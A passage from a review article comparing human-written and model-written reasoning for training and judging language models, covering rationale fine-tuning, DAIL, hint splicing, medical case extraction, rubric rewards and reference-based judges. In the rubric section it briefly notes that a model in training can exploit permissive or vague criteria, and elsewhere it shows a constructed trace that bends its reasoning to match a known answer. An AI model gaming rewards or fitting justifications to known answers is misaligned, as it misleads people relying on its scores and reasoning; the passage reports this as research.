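The result also held outside mathematics. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two groups of models differed by only about one point on average. Training on science questions instead of mathematics and using traces from a Gemma model both gave the same pattern.

This does not mean that models can learn from any kind of error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong-answer traces are nearly correct. In one, the model has to multiply a long chain of fractions in which almost everything cancels. It cancels correctly but starts from the second fraction instead of the first, and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The lemonade solution, by contrast, contains no sound method to learn.

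The wrong-answer traces also include more attempts at hard problems, because a model fails more often on them. If hard problems are better practice, this could offset some of the harm from the errors. Comparing equal numbers of right and wrong traces for each problem would remove this difference in difficulty.

The experiment has no human-written solutions, so it does not test whether people or models write better training texts. Models trained on traces that fail the answer check perform nearly as well as those trained on traces that pass, which suggests that the check explains little of the advantage of model traces in other studies.

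Yu and colleagues also tested a change to the loss that is relevant to style mismatch. The standard loss for a token with probability p is −log p, so raising the probability of "Ergo" from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers the loss about 20 times as much as raising "So" from 0.50 to 0.51. With a loss of −p, both changes lower the loss equally, so training puts less weight on unfamiliar words.

The alternative loss raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 22.8% to 37.4% with short solutions, averaging 426 tokens, but lowered it from 45.6% to 40.5% with long traces, averaging 9,062 tokens. Yu and colleagues suggest that long traces contain many improbable words that matter, such as those where the argument changes direction. Human solutions are often short and unfamiliar, so they might benefit from the alternative loss. If so, some of their disadvantage comes from how developers train on them rather than from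 the texts.

### When rationales lower accuracy

The main comparisons between human and model rationales don't include training on answers alone. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this option on 18 datasets in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on answers only and another on rationales followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, which were then filtered using an answer check.

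Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped with school science questions. But on 11 of the 18 datasets, the model did better without them. On one dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, rationales lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Better training settings reduced the drop to 4.7 points. The study of Alzheimer's risk prediction described earlier found similar harm.

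Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled 10 answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right, its error on that group is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average error over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of questions at each.

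On GSM8K, calibration error was 0.581 after training on answers alone and 0.037 after training with rationales. The answer-only model was badly overconfident. Rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 datasets, usually most where accuracy rose most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on answers alone can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of a single word, which is harder when the loss is spread over a long rationale.

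As a control, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale in three datasets with meaningless filler of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the content of the rationales had caused the harm, not the extra text before the answer.

They then examined 100 questions that only the model trained with rationales got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, only repeated the question in 23, and didn't match its conclusion in 2. One of the cases counted as missing the point is a news item about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. The model chose "Business" because the item concerned a company's decisions, which is defensible, but the answer key lists "Science/Technology". A model trained only on answers can learn how the dataset's builders tend to label such items, while reasoning from the meaning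 of the categories may lead to a different label.

Harder tasks gained more from rationales. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to predict the change from the accuracy of the answer-only model. As printed, their formula has a plus sign that would make rationales help on every task. The trend they describe requires a minus sign:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy after answer-only training

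By this estimate, rationales help when answer-only accuracy is below about 84% and hurt above that. The exact threshold is specific to Llama-2-7B and these datasets. The experiment used no human-written rationales, so it cannot show whether people would have avoided the illogical and empty ones. But it does show that a model-written rationale could be more useful for training than a human-written one and still be worse than no rationale.

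## Expert material rewritten by a model

Reinforcement learning, like an answer-consistency check, yields nothing for questions that a model never solves, because the model earns no reward to learn from. Experts have already solved many of these questions, but their solutions make poor training text. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the steps that experts skip. In one geometry solution, the expert relies on an angle being acute without proving it. A human reader can supply the missing proof, but a model trained on the text learns to skip such steps.

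Several teams therefore keep the expert's content and have a model change its form. The paraphrased MATH solutions and Nvidia's edited ones are small-scale examples of this.

### Expanding an expert's solution

Mendes and colleagues call their method DAIL, for Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning. It uses three copies of one model, which start out identical but receive different prompts. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt also includes the expert's solution. The negative reference's prompt contains the problem, the final answer if there is one, and a list of intermediate results without the reasoning that connects them.

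The simplest way to produce the training text is to have the teacher write it, with instructions to derive everything from scratch and never mention the solution. This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that does not reason at length. Qwen3, a reasoning model, often mentioned the solution anyway. For such models, the student and teacher write the trace together, one token at a time:

1. The student proposes the next token.
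2. The teacher, which has the expert's solution, calculates how probable that token is.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise the teacher samples a replacement.

This is meant to preserve the student's habits, such as checking its own work, while the teacher guides it. As printed, however, the rule gives the student very little influence. The teacher can give only one token a probability of 0.8 or more, so the student can only reinforce a choice the teacher would probably have made anyway. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student proposes it half the time, it appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 instead of 0.9. Traces written this way did train Qwen3-8B better than the teacher's own, but the student's habits are unlikely to be the reason.

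The student then trains on the finished text with this loss, added up over every token position:

L = Σ [ KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ × KL(student ‖ negative reference) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The first term moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and the second moves them away from those of the negative reference, which tends to jump from one known result to the next. Mendes and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so the second term has a much weaker effect than the first.

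Suppose the text could continue with either a justification or a jump to the next result. The teacher assigns the justification a probability of 70%, and the negative reference assigns it 20%. With the first term alone, the loss is smallest when the student also assigns it 70%, and adding the second term raises that value to about 75%.

For the main experiment, Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 AIME problems it had been unable to solve. Their solutions came from a wiki, so "expert" is a loose description of their authors. Rewriting made them about four times as long on average. The table shows how often at least one attempt was right, with 1 or 128 attempts per problem:

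| Training | AIME 2024–25: 1 / 128 | BeyondAIME: 1 / 128 | IMO-AnswerBench: 1 / 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% / 51.7% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 6.8% / 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, same 417 problems | 9.0% / 53.3% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 7.7% / 32.8% |
| The same, then with hints | 11.0% / 46.7% | 3.3% / 36.0% | 8.0% / 30.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, over 40,000 other problems | 12.0% / 41.7% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 7.7% / 27.8% |
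| DAIL | 8.8% / 63.3% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 6.4% / 37.8% |

With one attempt per problem, DAIL does no better than no training. With 128 attempts, it is the best method on all three tests, although on AIME it leads the untrained model by only seven problems out of 60. The gain is therefore useful mainly when something can pick the right answer out of many. The comparison also puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, since the 417 problems were chosen because the model almost never earns a reward on them.

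Two simpler methods that used the same problems left the model worse than it was before training. One trained it to imitate the human solutions directly, and the other used STaR's method of writing rationales from the answer alone. Direct imitation gave some of the best results on the training problems, which suggests that the model had memorised them.

The contrastive part of the loss contributes less than the rewriting. On BeyondAIME, the model solved 41 of 100 problems within 128 attempts before training, 44 after training without the contrastive term, and 46 after training with it.

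Mendes and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on 669 olympiad proofs written by a coach, which can't be verified by checking an answer. Complete reasoning traces would have been too long to generate, so they cut each one off after 256 tokens. The training data therefore showed how someone might begin working towards the expert's proof, but rarely how the proof ends. Even so, the trained models matched the untrained models' 128-attempt results with about half as many tokens.

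Another comparison used traces from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the training text instead. These traces gave better results than DAIL when the trained model could write 4,096 tokens (55% against 49%), but worse results at 512 tokens (15% against 18%). Expert solutions can thus partly replace a stronger model, which matters most to developers whose model is already the strongest available. However, DAIL did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5's overall score on the hard questions in HealthBench stayed at 0.16.

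### Shortcuts to a known result

When a model writes with the expert's solution in view, it fills the gaps the expert left, but it can also fit its reasoning to the known answer. In one trace, the model derived a result with an irrational part, then ignored that part to match that answer.

> In this constructed example, the stored answer is 12 and the trace reads, "Adding the two segments gives 12 + 5√3. The problem asks for an integer, so the length is 12."

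This trace passes an answer-consistency check, and its justification for answering 12 sounds reasonable because AIME answers are whole numbers. But 12 + 5√3 is about 20.7, so a model without the stored answer would have had no basis for writing 12. A model trained on such text learns to produce justifications that only work when the answer is already known.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer shapes a trace. Their answers came from a model, not from experts. They counted how much of the answer's distinctive vocabulary appears in the trace, and how much easier the answer is to predict after reading it. A third measure, trajectory anchoring, looks at the writing process:

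trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [ H(next token without the answer) − H(next token with the answer) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four continuations are equally likely without the answer, H is 2 bits. If seeing the answer leaves only two equally likely continuations, H falls to 1 bit, so the anchoring at that token is the difference, 1 bit.

On scaled scores, the obvious remedy of telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end lowered vocabulary overlap slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues offer the analogy of people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to, but they measured only the effect, not its cause.

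In the paper's own remedy, the model first writes an outline of steps without values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then expands it. This cut trajectory anchoring to 33.3 and also lowered the other two measures.

After training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Some of this drop comes from the training questions rather than from shortcuts, because they were general chat requests with little advanced mathematics. With the same kind of training questions, the best version of the outline method, which used a specially trained model to write the traces, reached 44.2%. The difference between the two methods is better evidence that shortcuts reduce accuracy, but it amounts to about three of the 30 problems, and the special training may account for some of it.

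Giving the teacher a solution may also help less than it appears to. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher that reasons at length supervises a copy of itself that answers without long reasoning. On new questions, teachers given only the problem raised the accuracy of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students by 16 to 23 points, while teachers also given the solution raised it by 6 to 11. Most of the benefit evidently came from the long reasoning. However, the solution helped students that already reasoned at length, by 3 to 7 points on the training questions.

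DAIL's teacher and student likewise receive different instructions as well as different information. A useful control would keep the teacher's instructions but remove the solution or replace it with one from another problem, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) does.

Other researchers limit the information they give the teacher. *SAPD* (2026) provides only the reference step that the student is currently learning, and *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) provides structured guidance instead of the full solution.

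### Hints inside a model's own trace

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, keep the solution away from the model that writes the trace. The writer is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. A tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a human-written reference solution and steps in only when the writer fails:

1. The tutor divides the reference solution into substeps.
2. The writer attempts the problem.
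3. If the tutor rejects the attempt, it counts the correct substeps and cuts the trace back to the last paragraph that made progress.
4. The tutor adds a hint in the writer's style, and the writer continues from there.

Hints have five levels. For the jar question, a level 0 hint would name the next goal, to find out whether the mass on the scale changes. A level 1 hint would add the claim to establish, that no vapour leaves. Level 2 suggests a method, level 3 outlines the whole argument, and level 4 carries out the step where the writer is stuck. The level rises when the writer makes no progress and falls when it does.

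In early runs, the writer often dismissed hints with a "Wait" or "But". The program therefore blocks such words and the marker that ends the reasoning for the first 200 tokens after each hint.

The procedure produced accepted traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of these contain hints. Mahdavi and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different sets of traces. They tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof:

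| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score (out of 7) | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own, unedited | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Writer's own, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Tutored | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| Tutored, without damaged traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| Also without excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

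The damaged traces included some that a model had shortened badly and some where reasoning had ended up in the final solution. Removing them raised the number of near-complete proofs from 25 to 41 of 1,440 attempts. Traces with excessive hints had reached level 4 without making progress. Removing those mostly helped the trained model finish its reasoning instead of repeating itself.

The tutored traces beat the unedited ones on both tests, but their advantage over the writer's correct traces is less certain on proofs. For the 2,009-trace set, the difference in mean score is 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.23. The tutor is a stronger model than the writer, and no experiment tested it as a tutor without the reference solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge rather than the human author's.

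The hints are also an exception to the pattern that familiar text works best for training. They make up only about 4% of the training tokens, but the student model gave them such low probability that they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of its initial loss. These improbable words often contained the idea that the writer had lacked. Mahdavi and colleagues have not tested whether learning to write the hints caused the improvement. Testing this would require training with the hints left out of the loss.

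### Reasons taken from clinicians' case reports

In medicine, experts have already published much of their reasoning. For MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 case reports and kept the 28,313 that contain the word "differential", which suggests a discussion of alternative diagnoses.

The model o4-mini then divided each report into a case description, a numbered list of reasons and a final diagnosis. Each reason had to combine a short summary with a direct quotation from the report. o4-mini also scored the reports, and 19,428 remained after the low-scoring ones were dropped. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the extracted material for invented details and other faults, and the 14,489 cases with no flagged faults became the dataset.

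Four physicians reviewed 100 of these cases. They found that 98% had no invented details, 92% had a diagnosis that was faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred, and 93% had faithful, clinically relevant reasons. If the sample is representative, about 1,000 of the 14,489 cases have faulty reasons. The review did not measure how many of the authors' reasons o4-mini had missed. *DiagTrace* (2026), a later benchmark built from case reports, checks for such omissions by measuring the share of diagnosis-relevant findings that the extracted record fully represents.

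One printed example has a fault that the filter should have caught. The patient has a rare breast tumour, sebaceous carcinoma. Both stored reasons depend on how the tumour's cells look or stain under a microscope, but the case description reports only a biopsy showing a more common early cancer. Gemini was instructed to flag any reason that uses information missing from the description. A model tested on this case would score lower on recall for leaving out reasons it had no evidence for.

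Wu and colleagues measured reference recall as well as accuracy before and after fine-tuning, which few training experiments do:

| Model | Reference recall | Right in one attempt | Right in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1% → 48.5% | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% |

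The average relative gain is about 29% for recall and 41% for ten-attempt accuracy. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. Accuracy also rose on 302 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine that were not in the dataset, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

The gains in recall are harder to interpret. For each case, Wu and colleagues measured recall on one randomly chosen right response out of ten, or on a wrong one if all ten were wrong. Fine-tuning increased the number of cases with at least one right response. If right responses mention more of the clinicians' reasons than wrong ones do, recall would rise even if the explanations for right answers had not changed.

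High recall can also hide poor reasoning. One patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant, and the stored reasons rule out three causes before the diagnosis of schizophrenia. The fine-tuned Llama model got full marks for mentioning all three. But its trace also rules out transplant rejection from missed medication "because" the drug's blood level was low, even though missed doses would cause a low level.

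The training text is more accurately labelled "extracted by a model from clinicians' reports" than "clinician-written". Clinicians supplied the facts, the arguments and much of the wording, since the model that combined the reasons into a trace was instructed to copy the quotations where possible and add no reasoning of its own. But models selected the passages, summarised them, determined what the case description would reveal and wrote the connecting text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used a stricter process at a smaller scale, in which clinicians screened each candidate case and corrected errors by hand.

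The original reports were written after the diagnosis was known, so they too may make the doctors' reasoning at the bedside look more direct than it was. Wu and colleagues did not train a model on machine-written reasons for the same cases, so their experiment shows that the extracted reasons are useful, but not that they are more useful than a model's own.

### Scoring rubrics made from expert answers

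An expert's answer can also guide training without the model ever having to reproduce its wording. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model turn each reference answer into a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. During reinforcement learning, the trained model writes its own responses and a judge checks them against the criteria:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

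Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The seven criteria in its rubric have a total weight of 5.3. A response that calculates correctly but recommends all 780 could meet the criteria for the formula, the working and the patient's data, which have a combined weight of 2.4. It would then receive a reward of 0.45, even though its advice is unsafe according to the reference answer.

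Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, which worked better. With this method, they compared several ways of using expert material to train Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench prompts:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates responses without a reference | 23.9% |
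| Judge compares responses with the expert answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no expert answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on the expert answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers gave the worst result when used as text to imitate and the best when used as material for a rubric. Rubrics based on expert answers did about as well as those physicians wrote, so using them would save a great deal of expert time. However, HealthBench scores responses with physicians' criteria, so the test favours models trained on similar criteria. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms direct comparison with the expert answer, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points.

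A rubric that a model writes from a reference answer may contain little material from that answer. For a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. Six of the rubric's seven criteria go beyond that sentence. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question. The model therefore generated most of this rubric, and the reference answer supports only the choice of ethanol.

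Later work changes both the criteria and who checks them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate rubric items for required steps, mistakes and useful alternative approaches, and the judge links each item to a numbered step in the solution. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, a rubric that people had revised was generally stricter than the versions three models wrote. The models' criteria were often too permissive or too vague, and a model in training can exploit either fault.

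## Tests of scoring with and without a reference

The rubric experiment measured references by their effect on a trained model. A more direct test is to score the same explanations with and without a reference and check which scores are closer to experts' judgments. Changing only the source of the reference then shows whether the source matters.

### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores compare the words of an explanation with those of the reference. Suppose the reference for the jar question is "The jar is sealed, so the mass stays the same", and a model writes "The jar is open, so the mass stays the same". The two sentences share nine of their ten words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. But the model's sentence is false, because vapour escapes from an open jar.

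Another model writes "No vapour escapes, so nothing changes the weight", which is correct but shares only "so" and "the" with the reference, so its F1 is 22%. Fuller answers also score lower. A text that repeats the reference word for word and adds 20 words about the wrong options has a precision of 10/30 and an F1 of 50%, far below the false sentence's score.

The standard scores refine this count. BLEU measures precision over sequences of up to four words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meanings, so "weight" can match "mass", but none of the five scores measures whether the argument is sound.

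e-SNLI ran into this problem in 2018, when it measured how much people's explanations of the same item overlapped with one another and with its models' explanations. The best model's explanations overlapped with people's more than people's did with one another, although many of the model's explanations were wrong. e-SNLI therefore relied on human ratings.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how well such scores recognise a correct response. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and each method had to pick the correct one with the help of a reference solution. The results are in Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement with human labels and 1 for perfect agreement:

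| Method | κ |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 |
| METEOR | 0.19 |
| ROUGE | 0.26 |
| Best comparison of whole-text meaning | 0.38 |
| Weakest judge model with the reference | 0.50 |
| Strongest judge model with the reference | 0.87 |

If guessing is right half the time, ROUGE's κ of 0.26 means it picked the correct response in 63% of the pairs, and BLEU did so in 51%.

### Medical explanations scored step by step

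MedThink-Bench, a medical benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests references that consist of separate reasoning steps. Its 500 questions come from ten public datasets and cover ten areas, from pathology to ethics. Two physicians independently wrote the steps for each question, and a third resolved their disagreements.

Twelve models answered the questions and explained their answers. Experts scored these explanations. GPT-4o-mini also scored them, once with the experts' steps and once without. Five text-similarity scores measured how closely the explanations matched the steps.

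| Scoring method | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without them | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

The second column uses Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

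Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.88 means that the judge with the steps agreed with the experts on the order of 62 pairs. Without the steps, it agreed on 35, which is little better than chance.

The reference-free judge also scored the models far too high. Its averages ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts' ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Without a reference list of steps to check against, it can treat the steps in a fluent explanation as complete. BERTScore, a text-similarity metric, gave its highest average to Med42-70B, which the experts ranked last.

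A reference does not make a weak judge reliable. Seven larger models used the experts' steps to score explanations by Llama-3.3-70B and gave averages between 0.52 and 0.55. Three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave the same explanations averages of 0.70 to 0.89. A judge that outputs "yes" for almost every step would produce averages this high.

GPT-4o-mini made mistakes too. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that appeared in the explanation but was later rejected. Long reasoning traces contain many abandoned ideas, so they give a judge more chances to make this mistake.

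### Did the experts use the same list?

The high correlation may partly come from a shared checklist. Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' scoring inconsistently. In one passage, the experts decide for themselves how many steps a question needs, then count how many of these the explanation contains. In another, they check whether the explanation contains each stored step.

If the second description is right, the experts and the judge did the same task with the same list. The correlation would then show that a model can do the checking in place of experts, but not that the list captures good reasoning. For example, an expert and a judge using the same three-step list might both give 2/3 to the student's one-sentence argument about the jar, even though the argument is complete. The reference-free judge would have to match the experts' scores without seeing the list they used.

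Under the first description, a weaker form of the problem remains. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues lists the same ten people as annotators and evaluators, so when rating they may have remembered the stored steps or applied the same idea of a full explanation. A cleaner test would have different experts rate the explanations before seeing a reference.

Expert scores of this kind may also favour long explanations. Experts gave MedGemma-27B the highest reasoning score (0.759), but it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly but scored lower for reasoning. Part of this mismatch may be real, since partly sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. But a model that writes more has more chances to mention a required step, and false steps do not lower its score. Comparing explanations of similar length would show how much of MedGemma's lead in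 reasoning depends on length.

Even so, the practical case for the method is strong. Scoring took the experts about 62 hours on average, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents.

### Taking the reference away

Two other studies removed the reference from a judge's prompt. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 model responses, half of them correct, to questions with a definite final answer. People had labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and a judge had to reproduce the label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

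| Judge | With the reference answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model judged far better with the answer in its prompt than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did without it. The smallest Llama model gained nothing from seeing the answer, which fits the poor results of small judges on MedThink-Bench.

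These references are final answers, and Yan and colleagues excluded proofs, so the judges mostly had to decide whether two answers were equivalent. They still made errors, often rejecting a response that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. For example, a judge might reject 2(x + 1) because the reference is 2x + 2.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five judge models had split three to two. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 71.8% on this set, partly because it was one of those five models. The best judges reached 87.9%. When the team used different judges to reward a small model during training, more accurate judges generally led to larger improvements, and weak ones could make the model worse.

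In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge writing without a reference, because writing tasks have no single correct text. The four tasks were filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, revising a draft and writing a whole piece. Thirty-six people with writing expertise rated responses from nine models. GPT-5.2 then scored pairs of these responses, and the team counted how often it preferred the same one as the human raters.

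| What the judge had | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No marking scheme | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Without the reference, the judge's choices between whole pieces were barely better than chance, at 56%. All these percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each comes from about 50 pairs. If so, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, but the drop from 92% is still too large to be luck.

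One sample text helps a surprising amount, given that many different texts would be acceptable. The sample may show the judge what professional quality looks like in that genre, rather than what content to expect. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the sample's author matters. They used professional human writing for most references, but replaced 10.5% with model-written texts that had won blind comparisons against the human ones.

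### Human and model-written references compared

Krumdick and colleagues ran the best test of authorship, using 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 new questions about business and finance. Experts wrote the new questions with full worked solutions, and the team verified each solution at least twice. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts judged whether each response was correct. The team then dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

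GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's existing references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 used the right formula but changed −3 to +3, got an area of 0 and concluded that there is no triangle.

The team edited these solutions to fix them, so the study's "human" references include 40 that GPT-4 drafted and people checked, correcting 15 of them.

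Five models then judged the responses with no reference, with a solution that the judge had written itself, or with the human reference. These are their κ values against the analysts' labels when they judged one response at a time:

| Judge | No reference | Its own solution | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
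| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The human reference helped every judge, especially on questions the judge could not answer. On those questions, GPT-4o's κ was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with its own solution and 0.67 with the human reference. On questions it could answer, the human reference raised its κ only from 0.46 to 0.59. A judge's own solution often repeats the misunderstanding that a reference should correct. When GPT-4o had to choose between two responses to a question it had got wrong, its own solution lowered its κ from 0.28 to 0.14. There were so few of these questions that the drop could be due to chance.

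According to the paper's abstract, the small Qwen model with better references agrees with people more than GPT-4o does with synthetic ones. This is true for single responses, where κ is 0.63 for Qwen with human references and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own solutions. But for pairs of responses, GPT-4o scores higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.56 for Qwen.

So far, the comparison mixes who wrote a reference with whether it was correct, because many of the judges' own solutions were wrong. To separate the two, Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o's verified solutions as references for only the questions it had answered correctly. They also tried references from other questions, and human references that people had edited to contain an error and a wrong answer.

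| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.61 |
| From another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The gap of 0.08 between human references and verified model-written ones is not statistically significant. Making the human references wrong lowers κ by 0.48. These results support Krumdick and colleagues' conclusion that correctness matters more than authorship. Authorship may still make a difference, since the human references were slightly ahead and a larger study might confirm a small advantage.

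Part of that advantage may come from the labels, because the analysts could see the human references while they judged. They could have rated a solution as less correct because it took a different route or rounded differently, and a judge given the same reference would do the same. Labels from analysts who had no reference would remove this bias.

The test also leaves out the roughly 30% of questions that GPT-4o could not solve. A builder needs a stronger model or a person to write correct references for these. Every question has a definite answer, so a judge may have used only the final answer in the reference. Giving the judge that answer without the solution would show whether the written reasoning adds anything.

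### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference only helps if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do, by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the replacement might be another goalkeeper, such as Jens Lehmann, or a random person. A model then wrote one response that matched the original answer and one that matched the replacement. The judge was told to mark a response correct if it matched the reference provided.

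The table shows the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. The detailed results suggest that the judges leaned toward rejection, since the largest drop came from judges rejecting responses that matched the replacement.

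The judges were following their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to know firmly. Telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step first increased the drop to 66.2 points.

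Lee and colleagues say that greater capability does not remove the weakness, but the results in their table are more hopeful. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost much less than the ordinary one. Model size alone did not help, but these two models followed the references much better.

Krumdick and colleagues found almost the opposite problem. Their judges usually followed the wrong references and rejected correct responses, although a few detected the error and disregarded the reference. The test material may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues often used absurd answers to well-known questions, while Krumdick and colleagues used difficult questions with worked solutions that contained a plausible error. A judge can easily reject an absurd answer, but it has little basis for rejecting a convincing solution to a problem it cannot solve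 itself.

This makes subtle errors in expert-level references especially harmful, because the questions that most need a reference are also those where a judge is least likely to detect an error in it. A judge that overrules a bad reference gives a fairer mark in that case, but its scores no longer follow one fixed standard. It is safer to have the judge flag the conflict so that a person can check the reference.

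### Good explanations that lose marks

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when it is only one of many acceptable texts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in news summaries. Their precision, the share of reported errors that were real, was much higher when they had the original article. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With the reference summary alone, the judges did no better than with neither text.

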